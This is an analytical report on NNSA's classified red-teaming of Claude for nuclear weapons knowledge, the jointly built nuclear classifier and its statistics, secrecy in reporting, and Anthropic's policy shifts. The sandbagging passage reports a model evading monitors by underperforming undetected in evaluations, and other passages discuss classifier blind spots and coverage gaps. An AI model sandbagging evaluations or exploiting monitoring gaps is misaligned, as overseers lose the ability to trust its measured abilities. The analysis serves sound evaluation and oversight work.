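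Khlaaf is right that a null result, meaning a test that finds no dangerous ability, cannot validate the questions. How much this matters depends on what the result is for. If Anthropic only wants to decide whether to release a particular model, and the model is harmless, it matters little whether the reason is its training data or something else. But NNSA also drew on the testing to write the risk indicators, and for that purpose it helps to know that the questions can detect dangerous knowledge when it is there. The result may not have been null, since NNSA could have found worrying answers and kept them secret.

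Her assumption about training data is more doubtful. The Livermore physicists had no access to secrets either, and they produced a document that is still largely classified. A capable enough model could presumably do some of that work from public physics. Claude 3 Sonnet, the first model NNSA tested, was probably too weak for that, but more recent models are much better at long technical work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Finding software flaws is different from designing weapons, partly because a model can check its software by running it. Still, the absence of secrets from the training data is less reassuring than it was in 2024.

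There are several other possible reasons for a poor result, and testers can check for most of them:

| Possible reason | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the relevant science. | Ask equally difficult questions whose answers are public. |
| The model refuses to answer. | Repeat the test on a version without refusal training. |
| The testers asked the wrong questions. | Plant some facts in a copy of the model and see whether a separate team can find them. |
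| The graders missed a good answer. | Mix in answers whose quality is already known. |
| The model underperforms on purpose. | Fine-tune it on a few correct answers and see whether its score jumps. |

Planting facts in a model would do the most to answer Khlaaf. A small group at NNSA could fine-tune a copy of Claude on a handful of classified facts, or on invented ones that are safer to handle, and give it to testers who do not know what the facts are. If the testers find most of them, a null result on the ordinary model is some evidence that it lacks such knowledge. The questions need improving if the testers find none. There is no public sign that NNSA has done this.

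A model may score low because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model managed to underperform in evaluations without detection. It was under adversarial instructions, so the result does not show that it would do this unprompted, but testers can no longer be entirely sure that a low score reflects what a model can do. OpenAI proposes either finding a test method that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities.

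The number of attempts also matters. None of OpenAI's 42 conversations with o1 was rated High. If they had been a random sample of the conversations a would-be weapon maker might have, the true share of High-risk ones could still be about 7 percent, because at that rate a sample of 42 would contain none about one time in twenty. Experts look for the worst cases rather than choosing questions at random, which makes the lack of High ratings more reassuring, but only if they know where to look, which is another reason to use testers with access to classified information.

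Someone who wants a weapon can also keep trying. If the model gives a useful answer once in a hundred attempts, 300 independent attempts have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one. But an amateur would have no way of knowing which of the 300 answers was right, and an uncleared grader has the same difficulty. A government with laboratories could test the promising ones. A low success rate is therefore much more reassuring if the threat is an individual than if it is a state.

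Search tools also change what a test measures. OpenAI worried that its deep research agent would look up the answers to test questions, which would make its score overstate its reasoning ability. A test of uplift should include searching, since a real user would let the agent search. The tester should then compare the results with those of a person who has the same web access and the same amount of time but no agent. The agent might add very little for a professional physicist but a lot for someone who would not know which papers to read first.

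If NNSA replaces the web with a stored collection of documents, the agent's performance will depend on which documents NNSA includes. A null result from a model tested without search applies only to that model when it cannot search. NNSA would need to repeat the test when Anthropic gives a model better tools, and probably when a large amount of relevant literature becomes public.

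## Building the nuclear classifier and checking that it works

By the spring of 2025, NNSA's staff had spent a year questioning Claude in the classified environment and presumably had a good idea of what a worrying nuclear conversation looks like. Around then, the agency and Anthropic began building the nuclear classifier. Anthropic announced it on August 21, 2025, so the joint work took only about four months.

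### From red-teaming to a working classifier

NNSA started by writing the risk indicators, which are meant not to flag discussions of nuclear energy, medicine and policy, according to Anthropic. The list is rightly not public, since a reader could learn from it what to avoid saying and perhaps what NNSA considers important.

NNSA could write such a list without putting secrets in it because an indicator can describe what a person is trying to do and leave out the technical answer. To take an invented example, a user might ask how to hide a purchase of specialized equipment from export authorities. An engineer without a clearance can recognize that as worrying without understanding what the equipment does. Other indicators probably depend on technical details, and NNSA would have had to describe those vaguely or omit them. If so, the classifier is weakest where a conversation is very technical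 and its purpose is not obvious.

Anthropic has not published how its teams turned the list into a classifier, but there are two common methods. One is to give a language model the list as instructions and have it grade each conversation. The other is to generate many labelled examples from the list and train a smaller model on them. Instructions are easier to change when NNSA revises an indicator, while a smaller model needs less computing power to run on a lot of traffic. Both methods usually produce a score, and Anthropic mentions scores, so someone had to choose the threshold above which a conversation counts as concerning.

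Testing the classifier was harder, because NNSA and Anthropic did not share the most obvious test material with each other. NNSA could not send its red-teaming transcripts, since the questions in them might be secret. Anthropic would not share its users' conversations, to protect their privacy. Removing names would not have helped much, because users also mention their employers and projects.

NNSA instead provided example prompts that it could share, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic considers bridging this gap between a security agency and a private company the hardest part of the project, harder than the technical work.

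NNSA then checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected label for each prompt. It is unclear who chose those labels. If Anthropic's staff did, NNSA's check mattered a great deal, because only cleared experts could notice that a seemingly harmless prompt touched on something sensitive.

Correcting a label can also disclose something. If NNSA changes a prompt's label from benign to concerning, Anthropic's engineers learn that something in the prompt matters, which comes close to the kind of confirmation that DOE's rules forbid. Starting from NNSA's own examples probably kept this risk small, because the agency had already decided it could share them.

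Anthropic revised the classifier in response to NNSA's comments, and the two repeated this cycle to improve precision, the share of flagged conversations that are actually concerning. The number of rounds is not public.

### The August 2025 results

In the test that Anthropic published, the classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were right. Anthropic did not publish how many prompts of each kind there were, but it is possible to work out the mix. The only errors were the 5.2 percent of concerning prompts that the classifier missed. If p is the share of all the prompts that were concerning, then

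1 − 0.052p = 0.962

and p is about 0.73. A test with 300 prompts would have had roughly 219 concerning prompts and 81 benign ones. The true total was a little higher, since FedScoop reported "more than 300". The smallest test of that size that fits the rounded percentages has 12 missed prompts out of about 315.

The 5.2 percent figure is the classifier's miss rate, the share of concerning prompts that it labelled benign. At that rate, about one dangerous conversation in twenty goes unnoticed. The classifier raised no false alarms in the test. Axios at first reported the figure as the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged, and later corrected the story. A false-alarm rate of 5.2 percent would mean 52,000 wrong flags for every million harmless conversations.

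The overall accuracy of 96.2 percent is the least useful of the three figures, because it depends on the mix of prompts. A classifier that labelled every prompt as concerning would have scored 73 percent on this test. If only one conversation in 10,000 were concerning, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99 percent accurate.

Zero false alarms is a good result, but 81 benign prompts are too few to show that the true rate is close to zero, just as OpenAI's 42 conversations with o1 were too few to rule out a High-risk one. When n independent trials produce no false alarms, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, which here is 3/81, or about 3.7 percent. The miss rate is also uncertain, with a 95 percent range of about 3 to 9 percent. Anthropic took the results to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational,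 medical or research discussions, but they are also compatible with it flagging one in thirty.

These ranges also assume that the prompts were independent. Anthropic generated them from a smaller number of examples, so many were probably variations on the same idea. If the 81 benign prompts were variations on just 20 ideas, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 15 percent.

### Why the test prompts may flatter the classifier

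The test prompts were probably easier to classify than real conversations, and a bigger sample would not fix that. NNSA wrote both the risk indicators and the example prompts, presumably with the same concerns in mind. Anthropic then built the classifier from the indicators and the test from the examples. A high score therefore shows that the classifier recognizes the kinds of conversation NNSA thought of, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier would recognize a kind missing from both the indicators and the examples.

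The style of the prompts may also matter. Anthropic probably generated them with a language model, which tends to write tidy messages with a clear purpose. Real users make spelling mistakes, switch languages, paste in long documents and change the subject halfway through. Someone who wanted a weapon would also have a reason to hide their intent, and it isn't clear that any of the synthetic prompts simulated this. Anthropic acknowledges that its test data consisted of clear examples and that real conversations often fall into gray areas.

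If Anthropic revised the classifier after each round of testing and then measured it again on the same prompts, the score would rise even if the classifier had only got better at those prompts. The usual precaution is to set some prompts aside and use them once, at the end. Anthropic has not said whether it did this. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier, which would be a problem only if they were the same prompts.

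NNSA could run a much harder test without giving away any secrets. It has a year or more of transcripts of real attempts by its own experts to get dangerous information out of Claude. Anthropic could put a copy of the classifier in the classified environment, next to the copy of Claude, and NNSA could run it on those transcripts. A classification reviewer would then have to clear only a few numbers for release, such as the detection rate for each broad type of conversation. Anthropic's engineers could not tune the classifier to transcripts they had never seen. Neither side has mentioned doing this, although most of what it requires is already in place.

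Breaking the misses down by type would be useful even for the existing test. If all twelve were of the same kind, the classifier would have a blind spot, which is more serious than random misses because a person who happened to write that way could have any number of conversations without Anthropic noticing.

### False alarms when dangerous conversations are rare

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, but the share among real users' prompts must be tiny, because most people who ask about nuclear subjects are students, engineers, patients, or people who have just read the news. The false-alarm rate is therefore far more important than the detection rate.

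Suppose that Claude's users have one million conversations about nuclear subjects and that 100 of them are concerning. Both numbers are invented, since Anthropic has not published real ones. At the detection rate from the test, the classifier would flag about 95 of the 100. How many harmless conversations it would flag along with them depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Concerning conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
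|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (the upper limit from the test) | 95 | about 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

All four false-alarm rates are compatible with the classifier making no mistakes on 81 benign test prompts. At a 1 percent rate, a reviewer would have to read more than 100 flagged conversations to find a concerning one. Even at 0.1 percent, more than nine flags in ten would be wrong. For about half the flags to be right, the rate would have to be around one in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low with synthetic prompts would take about 30,000 benign ones with no false alarms.

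Anthropic can estimate the false-alarm rate from real traffic instead of 30,000 synthetic prompts. Almost all real nuclear conversations are harmless, so the share that the classifier flags is nearly the same as its false-alarm rate. If it flags 1 percent, the false-alarm rate is about 1 percent, and nobody has to label any conversations. Anthropic should know this number from its monitoring and could publish it without disclosing any user's conversation or any of NNSA's indicators. Outsiders would learn much more from it than from the zero in the test.

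Low precision is also less of a problem if there is a second stage of review. If the classifier flags 95 concerning conversations and 10,000 harmless ones, and a more careful review then discards 99 percent of the harmless ones while keeping 95 percent of the concerning ones, about 90 concerning and 100 harmless conversations would be left, which a few people could read. A fairly crude classifier can therefore be good enough for choosing which conversations get a closer look, but by itself it would be a poor basis for taking action against a user.

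### How it did on real conversations

When Anthropic announced the classifier, the company was already running it on a percentage of Claude traffic as an "experimental addition" to its other safeguards. Anthropic reported that real traffic was "more complex and surprising" than the test data but that the classifier still performed well. It gave two examples but no figures.

The first involved false alarms. Anthropic found that the classifier had flagged some conversations that mentioned nuclear weapons only in discussing recent events in the Middle East. These events were presumably the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. If so, the classifier was in use at least two months before the announcement. A test using invented questions on energy, medicine and policy would not have revealed these false alarms. The false-alarm rate can therefore jump when thousands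 of people start asking about the same crisis, which is also when the company's reviewers are busiest.

Anthropic caught these mistakes through hierarchical summarization, in which a language model summarizes individual conversations and then summarizes the summaries, so that a reviewer can see many conversations together. A question about enriched uranium that can look suspicious by itself is obviously about the news when a hundred similar ones arrive on the day of an air strike. This second review corrected the labels in the cases Anthropic described. A real attempt during the same week could get lost among the news conversations, and the company has not said whether it tested for that.

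The other example is more encouraging. Some Anthropic red-teamers tested Claude with deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged the prompts as potentially harmful. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red-teamers did not write their prompts with the classifier in mind. But they were trying to provoke Claude and probably did little to disguise their purpose. Anthropic did not report how many of their prompts the classifier missed, and it has not described a case in which the classifier caught an outsider trying to misuse the model.

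The detection rate among real users is very hard to measure. In the invented example above, the classifier misses about 5 conversations in a million, so a reviewer would have to read around 190,000 unflagged conversations to find one of them. Airports have a similar problem with X-ray screening, so they insert images of weapons to see whether the screeners notice. Anthropic's red-teamers did something like this by accident. The company could measure the detection rate for live traffic by doing it regularly, ideally with unclassified prompts that NNSA's experts write and send through ordinary accounts.

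How much the classifier can catch also depends on how much traffic it covers, and Anthropic has not published the percentage. Suppose it is 10 percent. If Anthropic picks conversations at random, someone with one concerning conversation has about a 9 percent chance of being flagged, and someone with 20 has about an 86 percent chance of being flagged at least once, assuming that the classifier's errors are independent. But if Anthropic picks accounts at random and monitors everything they do, nine out of ten such people will never be flagged, however many concerning conversations they have. Sampling conversations therefore seems better for catching a sustained effort, such as a weapons project. Running the classifier on all traffic would be better still, if Anthropic can afford it.

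### Flagging and blocking

A classifier can flag a conversation for review while the user carries on, or it can block the model from answering. Several news reports confused the two. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) described a tool that can block "concerning" conversations and gave building nuclear reactors as an example, although the classifier is not supposed to flag discussion of reactors. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), whose readers mostly work in the nuclear field, also reported that Anthropic planned to block such conversations. Anthropic's announcement described monitoring traffic and reviewing flagged conversations, and did not mention blocking.

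The classifier can label conversations in real time, so Anthropic could probably use it to block answers, but there are good reasons to flag nuclear conversations instead. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, blocking would turn away about 10,000 harmless users in the example above, many of them students and engineers. With flagging, those users lose some privacy because Anthropic looks at their conversations again, but they still get their answers.

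Blocking, unlike silent flagging, also gives the user information. Someone who sees which questions Claude refuses can work out roughly where the boundary is, which is sensitive information in this field. If Claude refuses a question only when it includes a particular detail, that suggests the detail matters.

A flagged user may already have the answer by the time anyone reviews the conversation. This delay is more serious for a radiological device, which someone could build fairly quickly, than for a nuclear weapon, which takes years and needs material that is hard to get. Learning about a nuclear weapons project a day late still leaves time to act. In both cases, Claude is also trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a flag does not necessarily mean that the user got any help.

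Flagging also has some value even if the model has nothing dangerous to offer, because it can identify people who keep asking for help with a bomb. That value depends on what Anthropic does with the conversations still flagged after its review, which it did not explain in the announcement. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf considers the classifier moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

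### Whether Anthropic still uses it

There is no clear public statement that the nuclear classifier was still running in 2026. The available evidence is mostly about blocking classifiers and is somewhat inconsistent.

*Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, an Anthropic help page for a model released shortly after the announcement, describes filters that block messages related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the page, the filters are meant to stop long, complete weapons workflows without blocking general science and education, but they sometimes flag normal content. Users whose messages are blocked by mistake can switch to the older Claude Sonnet 4, and vetted researchers can ask for special access. The page does not mention NNSA, so it is unclear whether the nuclear part of these filters is related to the joint classifier.

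Later documents hardly mention nuclear weapons. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the blocking classifiers on all the company's recent leading models as covering harmful chemical and biological use. It also lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of competing AI. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, has sections on chemical and biological risk and on cybersecurity but none on nuclear risk. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, does not list nuclear questions among the subjects that can lead to a block.

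The nuclear classifier's absence from the page that explains to users why Claude stopped answering does not mean that Anthropic has dropped it. A tool that only flags conversations would not appear there. The company's compliance framework, which California law requires it to publish, still covers radiological and nuclear threats and how Anthropic mitigates them. Most likely, the classifier still runs in the background or has become part of a broader monitoring system. But Anthropic could also have switched it off, and nobody outside the company would be able to tell.

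Anthropic can run the classifier without the government, but it needs NNSA to revise the risk indicators and check new labels. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an agency spokesperson who confirmed in March that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. If the joint work stopped then, the indicators still reflect what NNSA learned from models that are now well over a year old. Newer models can carry out long technical tasks by themselves, and the worrying signs in those sessions may differ from the ones in a chat.

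Nuclear engineers do not seem to have complained publicly about the classifier, but this is little evidence that it works well, because users never see its flags. The biology classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which do interrupt users, set off many false alarms, and an update in August 2026 cut the interruptions by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If the nuclear classifier had a similar problem, only Anthropic's reviewers would know.

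### Use by other developers

Anthropic promised to share its approach to the classifier through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It hoped that any developer could build a similar safeguard in partnership with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

It seems optimistic to say that another company could "easily" reuse this work. It could reuse the general method and perhaps the synthetic prompts, but it would also need the risk indicators. NNSA wrote those and controls who may read them, so Anthropic probably cannot share them without permission. The company would also have to choose its own threshold, because its users ask different questions from Claude's, and set up its own review of flagged conversations. This is still far less work than the original project, because NNSA would not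 have to spend another year red-teaming to find out what a worrying conversation looks like.

No other company appears to have announced that it uses the classifier or one like it. During 2025 the Frontier Model Forum held workshops on AI and nuclear security with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts there said that progress on weapons is difficult without access to highly classified information. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) reports that the participants concentrated instead on the security of civilian nuclear materials and facilities. It mentions classifiers once, as one of several possible safeguards, with a link to Anthropic's work. It describes them as a way "to flag keywords", which understates what they do, since a keyword filter could not distinguish a reactor engineer from a weapons designer.

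Companies may have adopted the classifier without saying so. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page says that publishing on this subject could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it, so the Forum releases material only after expert review. A company might also prefer not to tell its users that it monitors their nuclear conversations. But Anthropic got favorable press for its announcement, so a competitor with a similar tool would have some incentive to mention it.

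The Forum's change of direction also raises the question of what the classifier should detect. The experts at its workshops considered the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities the most severe outcomes. They worried that an AI model could help by piecing together public information about a site, planning an attack, or writing convincing messages to deceive its staff. Such conversations might contain no weapons physics, and the classifier might well label them benign because NNSA designed its indicators to find conversations about developing nuclear weapons.

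The Frontier Model Forum goes further and suggests that focusing on the security of facilities may be more appropriate than focusing on what AI models can do, because an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material. This is a reasonable argument for spending most of the money on facilities, but a less persuasive one against using a classifier that already exists, since monitoring conversations costs little compared with guarding a reactor. NNSA could cheaply improve the classifier by adding indicators for theft and sabotage. Much of the information about how particular sites are protected is sensitive or classified, so the agency and the companies would again need synthetic prompts to test the indicators.

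## Reporting results that cannot be published

NNSA's findings about Claude stay in the classified environment, but they matter to many people outside it. Anthropic has to decide whether to release a model, Congress funds the testing, and the public uses the product.

### What each party learns

Anthropic's fullest account of the reporting arrangement is one paragraph in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic writes there that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and does not publish the results of NNSA's. It does not see most of those results either, because NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive nuclear information.

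The rest of the picture needs some inference:

| Party | What it learns | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA's cleared testers | The questions, the model's answers and the grades | Follows from the set-up |
| Anthropic | Summary measures and guidance, plus the risk indicators and example prompts for the classifier | Documented |
| The President | An annual assessment, which NSM-25 required until June 2026 | The duty is documented, but not whether DOE delivered anything |
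| Other agencies | Whatever NNSA shares with cleared staff who need it | Inferred from the general rules on secrecy |
| Congress | Presumably a classified briefing, if a committee asks for one | Inferred, with no public sign that one took place |
| Other AI developers | The general approach to the classifier, through the Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic promised this |
| The public | That NNSA tests Claude, and how the classifier did on synthetic prompts | Documented |

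"High-level metrics" could mean a score for each broad subject or just a comparison with the previous model. Either would show Anthropic whether the risk is rising, but not which answers worried the testers, which makes it hard for the company to notice a badly run test. In its own biology evaluations, Anthropic studies the cases where the model failed and rewrites the prompts until it does better, but the people who know how to do this never see the failures in the nuclear tests.

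In the card's paragraph, Anthropic describes a partnership to evaluate "our AI models" but does not state that NNSA tested Opus 4.6, or that it did so before the release. According to the card, the results inform the development of safeguards, but it is unclear whether they also inform the decision to release a model.

In the card, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 does not reach its "CBRN-4" threshold, the point at which a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence it published for this conclusion is about biology. NNSA's guidance may have supported the nuclear part, but readers cannot check this.

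### How nuclear risk left the safety policy

The threshold came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. For most of 2025 the policy treated the four kinds of weapon together. Anthropic added the threshold for state programmes in March of that year and kept the combined category in version 2.2, which took effect in May.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But Anthropic later explained that biological weapons were "a major initial focus" of both the tests and the safeguards because of how severe the consequences could be.

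Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, has two weapons thresholds, one for known chemical and biological weapons and one for new ones. The thresholds no longer cover radiological or nuclear weapons. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic calls the version a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement for the reasons. In that announcement, Anthropic (2026) discusses the difficulty of measuring biological risk at some length but does not mention nuclear weapons.

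In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund noted that the policy gave no explanation and suggested that Anthropic might now consider these risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

Anthropic gave a reason in a footnote on page 62 of its *Risk Report* (2026), the first of a series that the new policy requires. The company wrote that knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more, whereas radiological and nuclear threats are "more bottlenecked by access to materials". It therefore decided to concentrate on chemical and biological weapons "for the time being", and added that it was working closely with DOE to make sure it was modelling nuclear risks adequately. This reason concerns how much difference AI makes, which is not quite what Williams and Freund guessed.

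Anthropic's argument about materials is a good reason to worry less about amateurs building nuclear bombs. It works less well for state programmes, which Anthropic had added to its policy only eleven months earlier. A state without nuclear material can try to produce it, but that takes a great deal of knowledge, which is why the Atomic Energy Act makes much of that knowledge secret. Like xAI's similar argument, Anthropic's is weaker for radiological devices.

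Later documents follow the new policy. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) measures the models against "CB-1" and "CB-2", thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the second Risk Report, from August 2026, covers autonomy, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Nuclear risk stayed in the compliance framework that Anthropic must publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. When Anthropic introduced that framework, it described its voluntary policy as the place for best practices that may go beyond legal requirements. But the legal framework now covers nuclear weapons, and the voluntary thresholds do not. Anthropic also praised the law for preventing developers from quietly abandoning their safety commitments later, yet it moved nuclear weapons out of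 its voluntary policy fairly quietly, giving the reason in a footnote elsewhere.

The testing may have continued after February 2026. But Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer includes a nuclear threshold, so the policy no longer requires the company to state whether a model has crossed one.

### Why a secret result is hard to trust

Oliver Stephenson, an AI expert at the Federation of American Scientists, takes the nuclear risk seriously and welcomes cooperation between AI companies and the government. But he criticized the classifier in Gault's WIRED article. He wanted Anthropic to describe in more detail the risk model it was worried about, and he warned that classification requires a lot of trust in the people who decide what the classifier should look for.

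Both complaints also apply to the testing. Anthropic could answer the first without NNSA's help by stating whether it is mainly worried about terrorists or states, and about nuclear weapons or radiological devices. The footnote in the Risk Report does a little of this. The second complaint is harder to answer because it is about the quality of work that outsiders cannot see.

An invented example shows how much the quality matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has dangerous nuclear knowledge. A strong test would find that knowledge 90 percent of the time and a weak test only 10 percent of the time, and neither ever raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous after all is:

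- strong test: (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1 percent
- weak test: (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 9 percent

A null result removes most of the worry if the test was strong, but hardly any if it was weak. A reader who considers the two equally likely would end up with an estimate of about 5 percent. Evidence that the test was strong would then lower the estimate to about 1 percent, a drop almost as large as the one from the null result itself.

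In practice the reader knows even less, because nobody has announced that NNSA found nothing. Anthropic's release of a model is weak evidence of a good result, since the company could also respond to a bad result by adding safeguards and then releasing the model.

Anthropic's managers have a milder version of this problem. For Opus 4.6, internal teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, a separate team criticized it, and the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy made the final decision. The critics could examine a biology test in detail, but they could do little with a summary from NNSA except accept it or ask for more information.

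NNSA is fairly independent because, unlike a contractor that relies on testing fees, it does not depend on Anthropic for money. But its laboratories use Claude, and it both wrote the risk indicators and checked the classifier built from them. A second opinion would be useful, even if everyone involved is honest.

The new policy provides for an outside reviewer, who gets a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and publishes a judgment, including whether the company's redactions were reasonable and whether they affected the reviewer's disagreements. Anthropic may redact material because of national security restrictions. The review is required only if a report both covers models that could dramatically speed up research and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.

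The nuclear results would be a clear example of such a redaction if the Risk Report covered them, but nuclear weapons are outside its scope, so the reviewer has no redaction to judge. Even if the report did cover them, a reviewer with the full text would see only NNSA's summary, because that is all Anthropic has. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects a majority of the company's board, the power to request a review. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust did not request one for the August report.

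Regular reporting can reveal embarrassing facts. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapons classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models, from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. If the nuclear classifier had a similar gap, Anthropic would have no regular report in which to disclose it.

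### The case for silence

NNSA has good reasons to publish very little. Detailed results are too sensitive because a list of questions would show what weapons experts consider important, and scores for each subject would show where a model's answers are useful.

Publishing even the bare finding that a model is dangerous carries a risk specific to AI. Anthropic could fix or withdraw its own model, but any dangerous knowledge Claude has probably came from text that other developers also use, and some of them release their models' weights for anyone to download. An announcement that Claude had worked out something dangerous would suggest that one of those models might do the same, and nobody can recall a model that people have already copied.

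Announcing that a model lacks dangerous knowledge can also help a weapons programme. A programme that relies on a chatbot's wrong answers may waste months on them. If NNSA announced that Claude's answers on some subject were useless, the programme could avoid that delay.

A series of results reveals more than a single result. If NNSA reported that one model passed and its successor failed, a hostile government could ask both the same questions and study where the answers differ. This is a more realistic worry with states than with amateurs, who would not know which differences mattered.

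Publication might also discourage companies from taking part, since they submit their models voluntarily and might not do so if they expected a public failing grade. NNSA's testers might write more cautiously if they knew the public would read their conclusions.

These arguments are strong for the questions, answers and detailed scores, but much weaker for facts about how NNSA carried out the test. A hostile government gains almost nothing from learning that twelve experts spent three weeks testing a particular model.

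### What could be published safely

Anthropic has itself proposed a federal law under which developers would publish summaries of their tests and results, and it included nuclear harms among the risks to assess. The Opus 4.6 card falls well short of that for nuclear weapons. A law of this kind would need an exception for classified results, but the exception need not cover everything about the test:

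| What to publish | What it would tell outsiders | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model and the dates of the test | Whether NNSA finished before the public got the model | Very low |
| The number of experts and the hours they spent | Roughly how thorough the test was | Very low |
| The access they had | Which kinds of misuse the result applies to | Low |
| The share of planted facts that the testers found | Whether finding nothing means much | Low, if NNSA does not describe the facts |
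| Yes or no against a threshold set in advance | The result itself | Moderate, and higher for a yes |

Publishing the first item would reveal little new, since Axios reported in 2024 which Claude models NNSA was testing and when the pilot was due to end. Anthropic could give the same information in one line of each system card.

"Access" means whether the testers had a version of the model without refusal training, whether it could search, and whether they could fine-tune it. According to Anthropic's February Risk Report, the company is willing to serve Claude Gov, its product for government customers, on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret networks without its usual blocking classifiers. NNSA's testers may therefore have worked without those classifiers too, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

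The planted facts are ones NNSA would hide in a copy of the model to check whether its testers can find them. Reporting that the testers found 18 of 20 would reveal nothing about nuclear weapons. That result would be the most useful item in the table for telling a strong test from a weak one, but NNSA would have to run the exercise first.

A published yes-or-no result needs a threshold that the public can read. Anthropic's former threshold for state programmes would be a reasonable start, along with the baseline from its CBRN evaluations, which was the tools available in 2023. NNSA could keep the detailed grading criteria secret, but it would also have to promise to publish a result for every model. If it published passes for five models and nothing for the sixth, readers would guess that the sixth had failed.

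If even that is too revealing, NNSA could issue the same statement for every model it clears, saying that it tested the model before release and that the company has put in place the safeguards NNSA asked for. The statement would be true whether or not the testers found a problem, so it would not reveal the result. Outsiders would learn less than they would from a yes or no, but they would still know considerably more than they do now.

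Anthropic could also disclose whether the nuclear classifier is still running. In the same Risk Report, the company wrote that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring (checking conversations after the fact) as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons, because the results were not actionable enough. The nuclear classifier, as Anthropic described it in 2025, seems to do much the same kind of monitoring, so the company may have reached the same conclusion about it.

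Someone other than NNSA and Anthropic should examine the classified record to judge the quality of the test. The evaluation group METR (2026) offers a model for reporting such a review. METR reviewed the automated research part of the February Risk Report, and Anthropic planned changes to that part. METR then published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that readers use the original. Outsiders can therefore see what METR thought before the company responded.

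A reviewer of the nuclear testing would need clearances and NNSA's permission, which rules out most AI safety groups. DOE's inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, could probably do the review with the help of a few retired weapons scientists. The public version could be a single page on whether the test was good enough to support NNSA's conclusions. NSM-25 required DOE to make nearly the same judgment every year, though only for the President. Now that the memorandum is no longer in effect, Congress could put the requirement into law and ask for an unclassified summary.

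## Keeping access when the company and the government fall out

NNSA can test Claude only while Anthropic is willing to provide it and the government is willing to use it. Either side can end the arrangement without telling the public. In 2026 the government came close to ending it, and may have ended it temporarily, because of a dispute unrelated to the testing.

### The dispute over military use

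Early that year, Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to Salem, the talks reached a critical point over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

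On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop at once, while the Pentagon got six months (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). But the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) quotes the President as giving six months to "Agencies like" the Pentagon, so DOE could perhaps have claimed the same period for its classified work.

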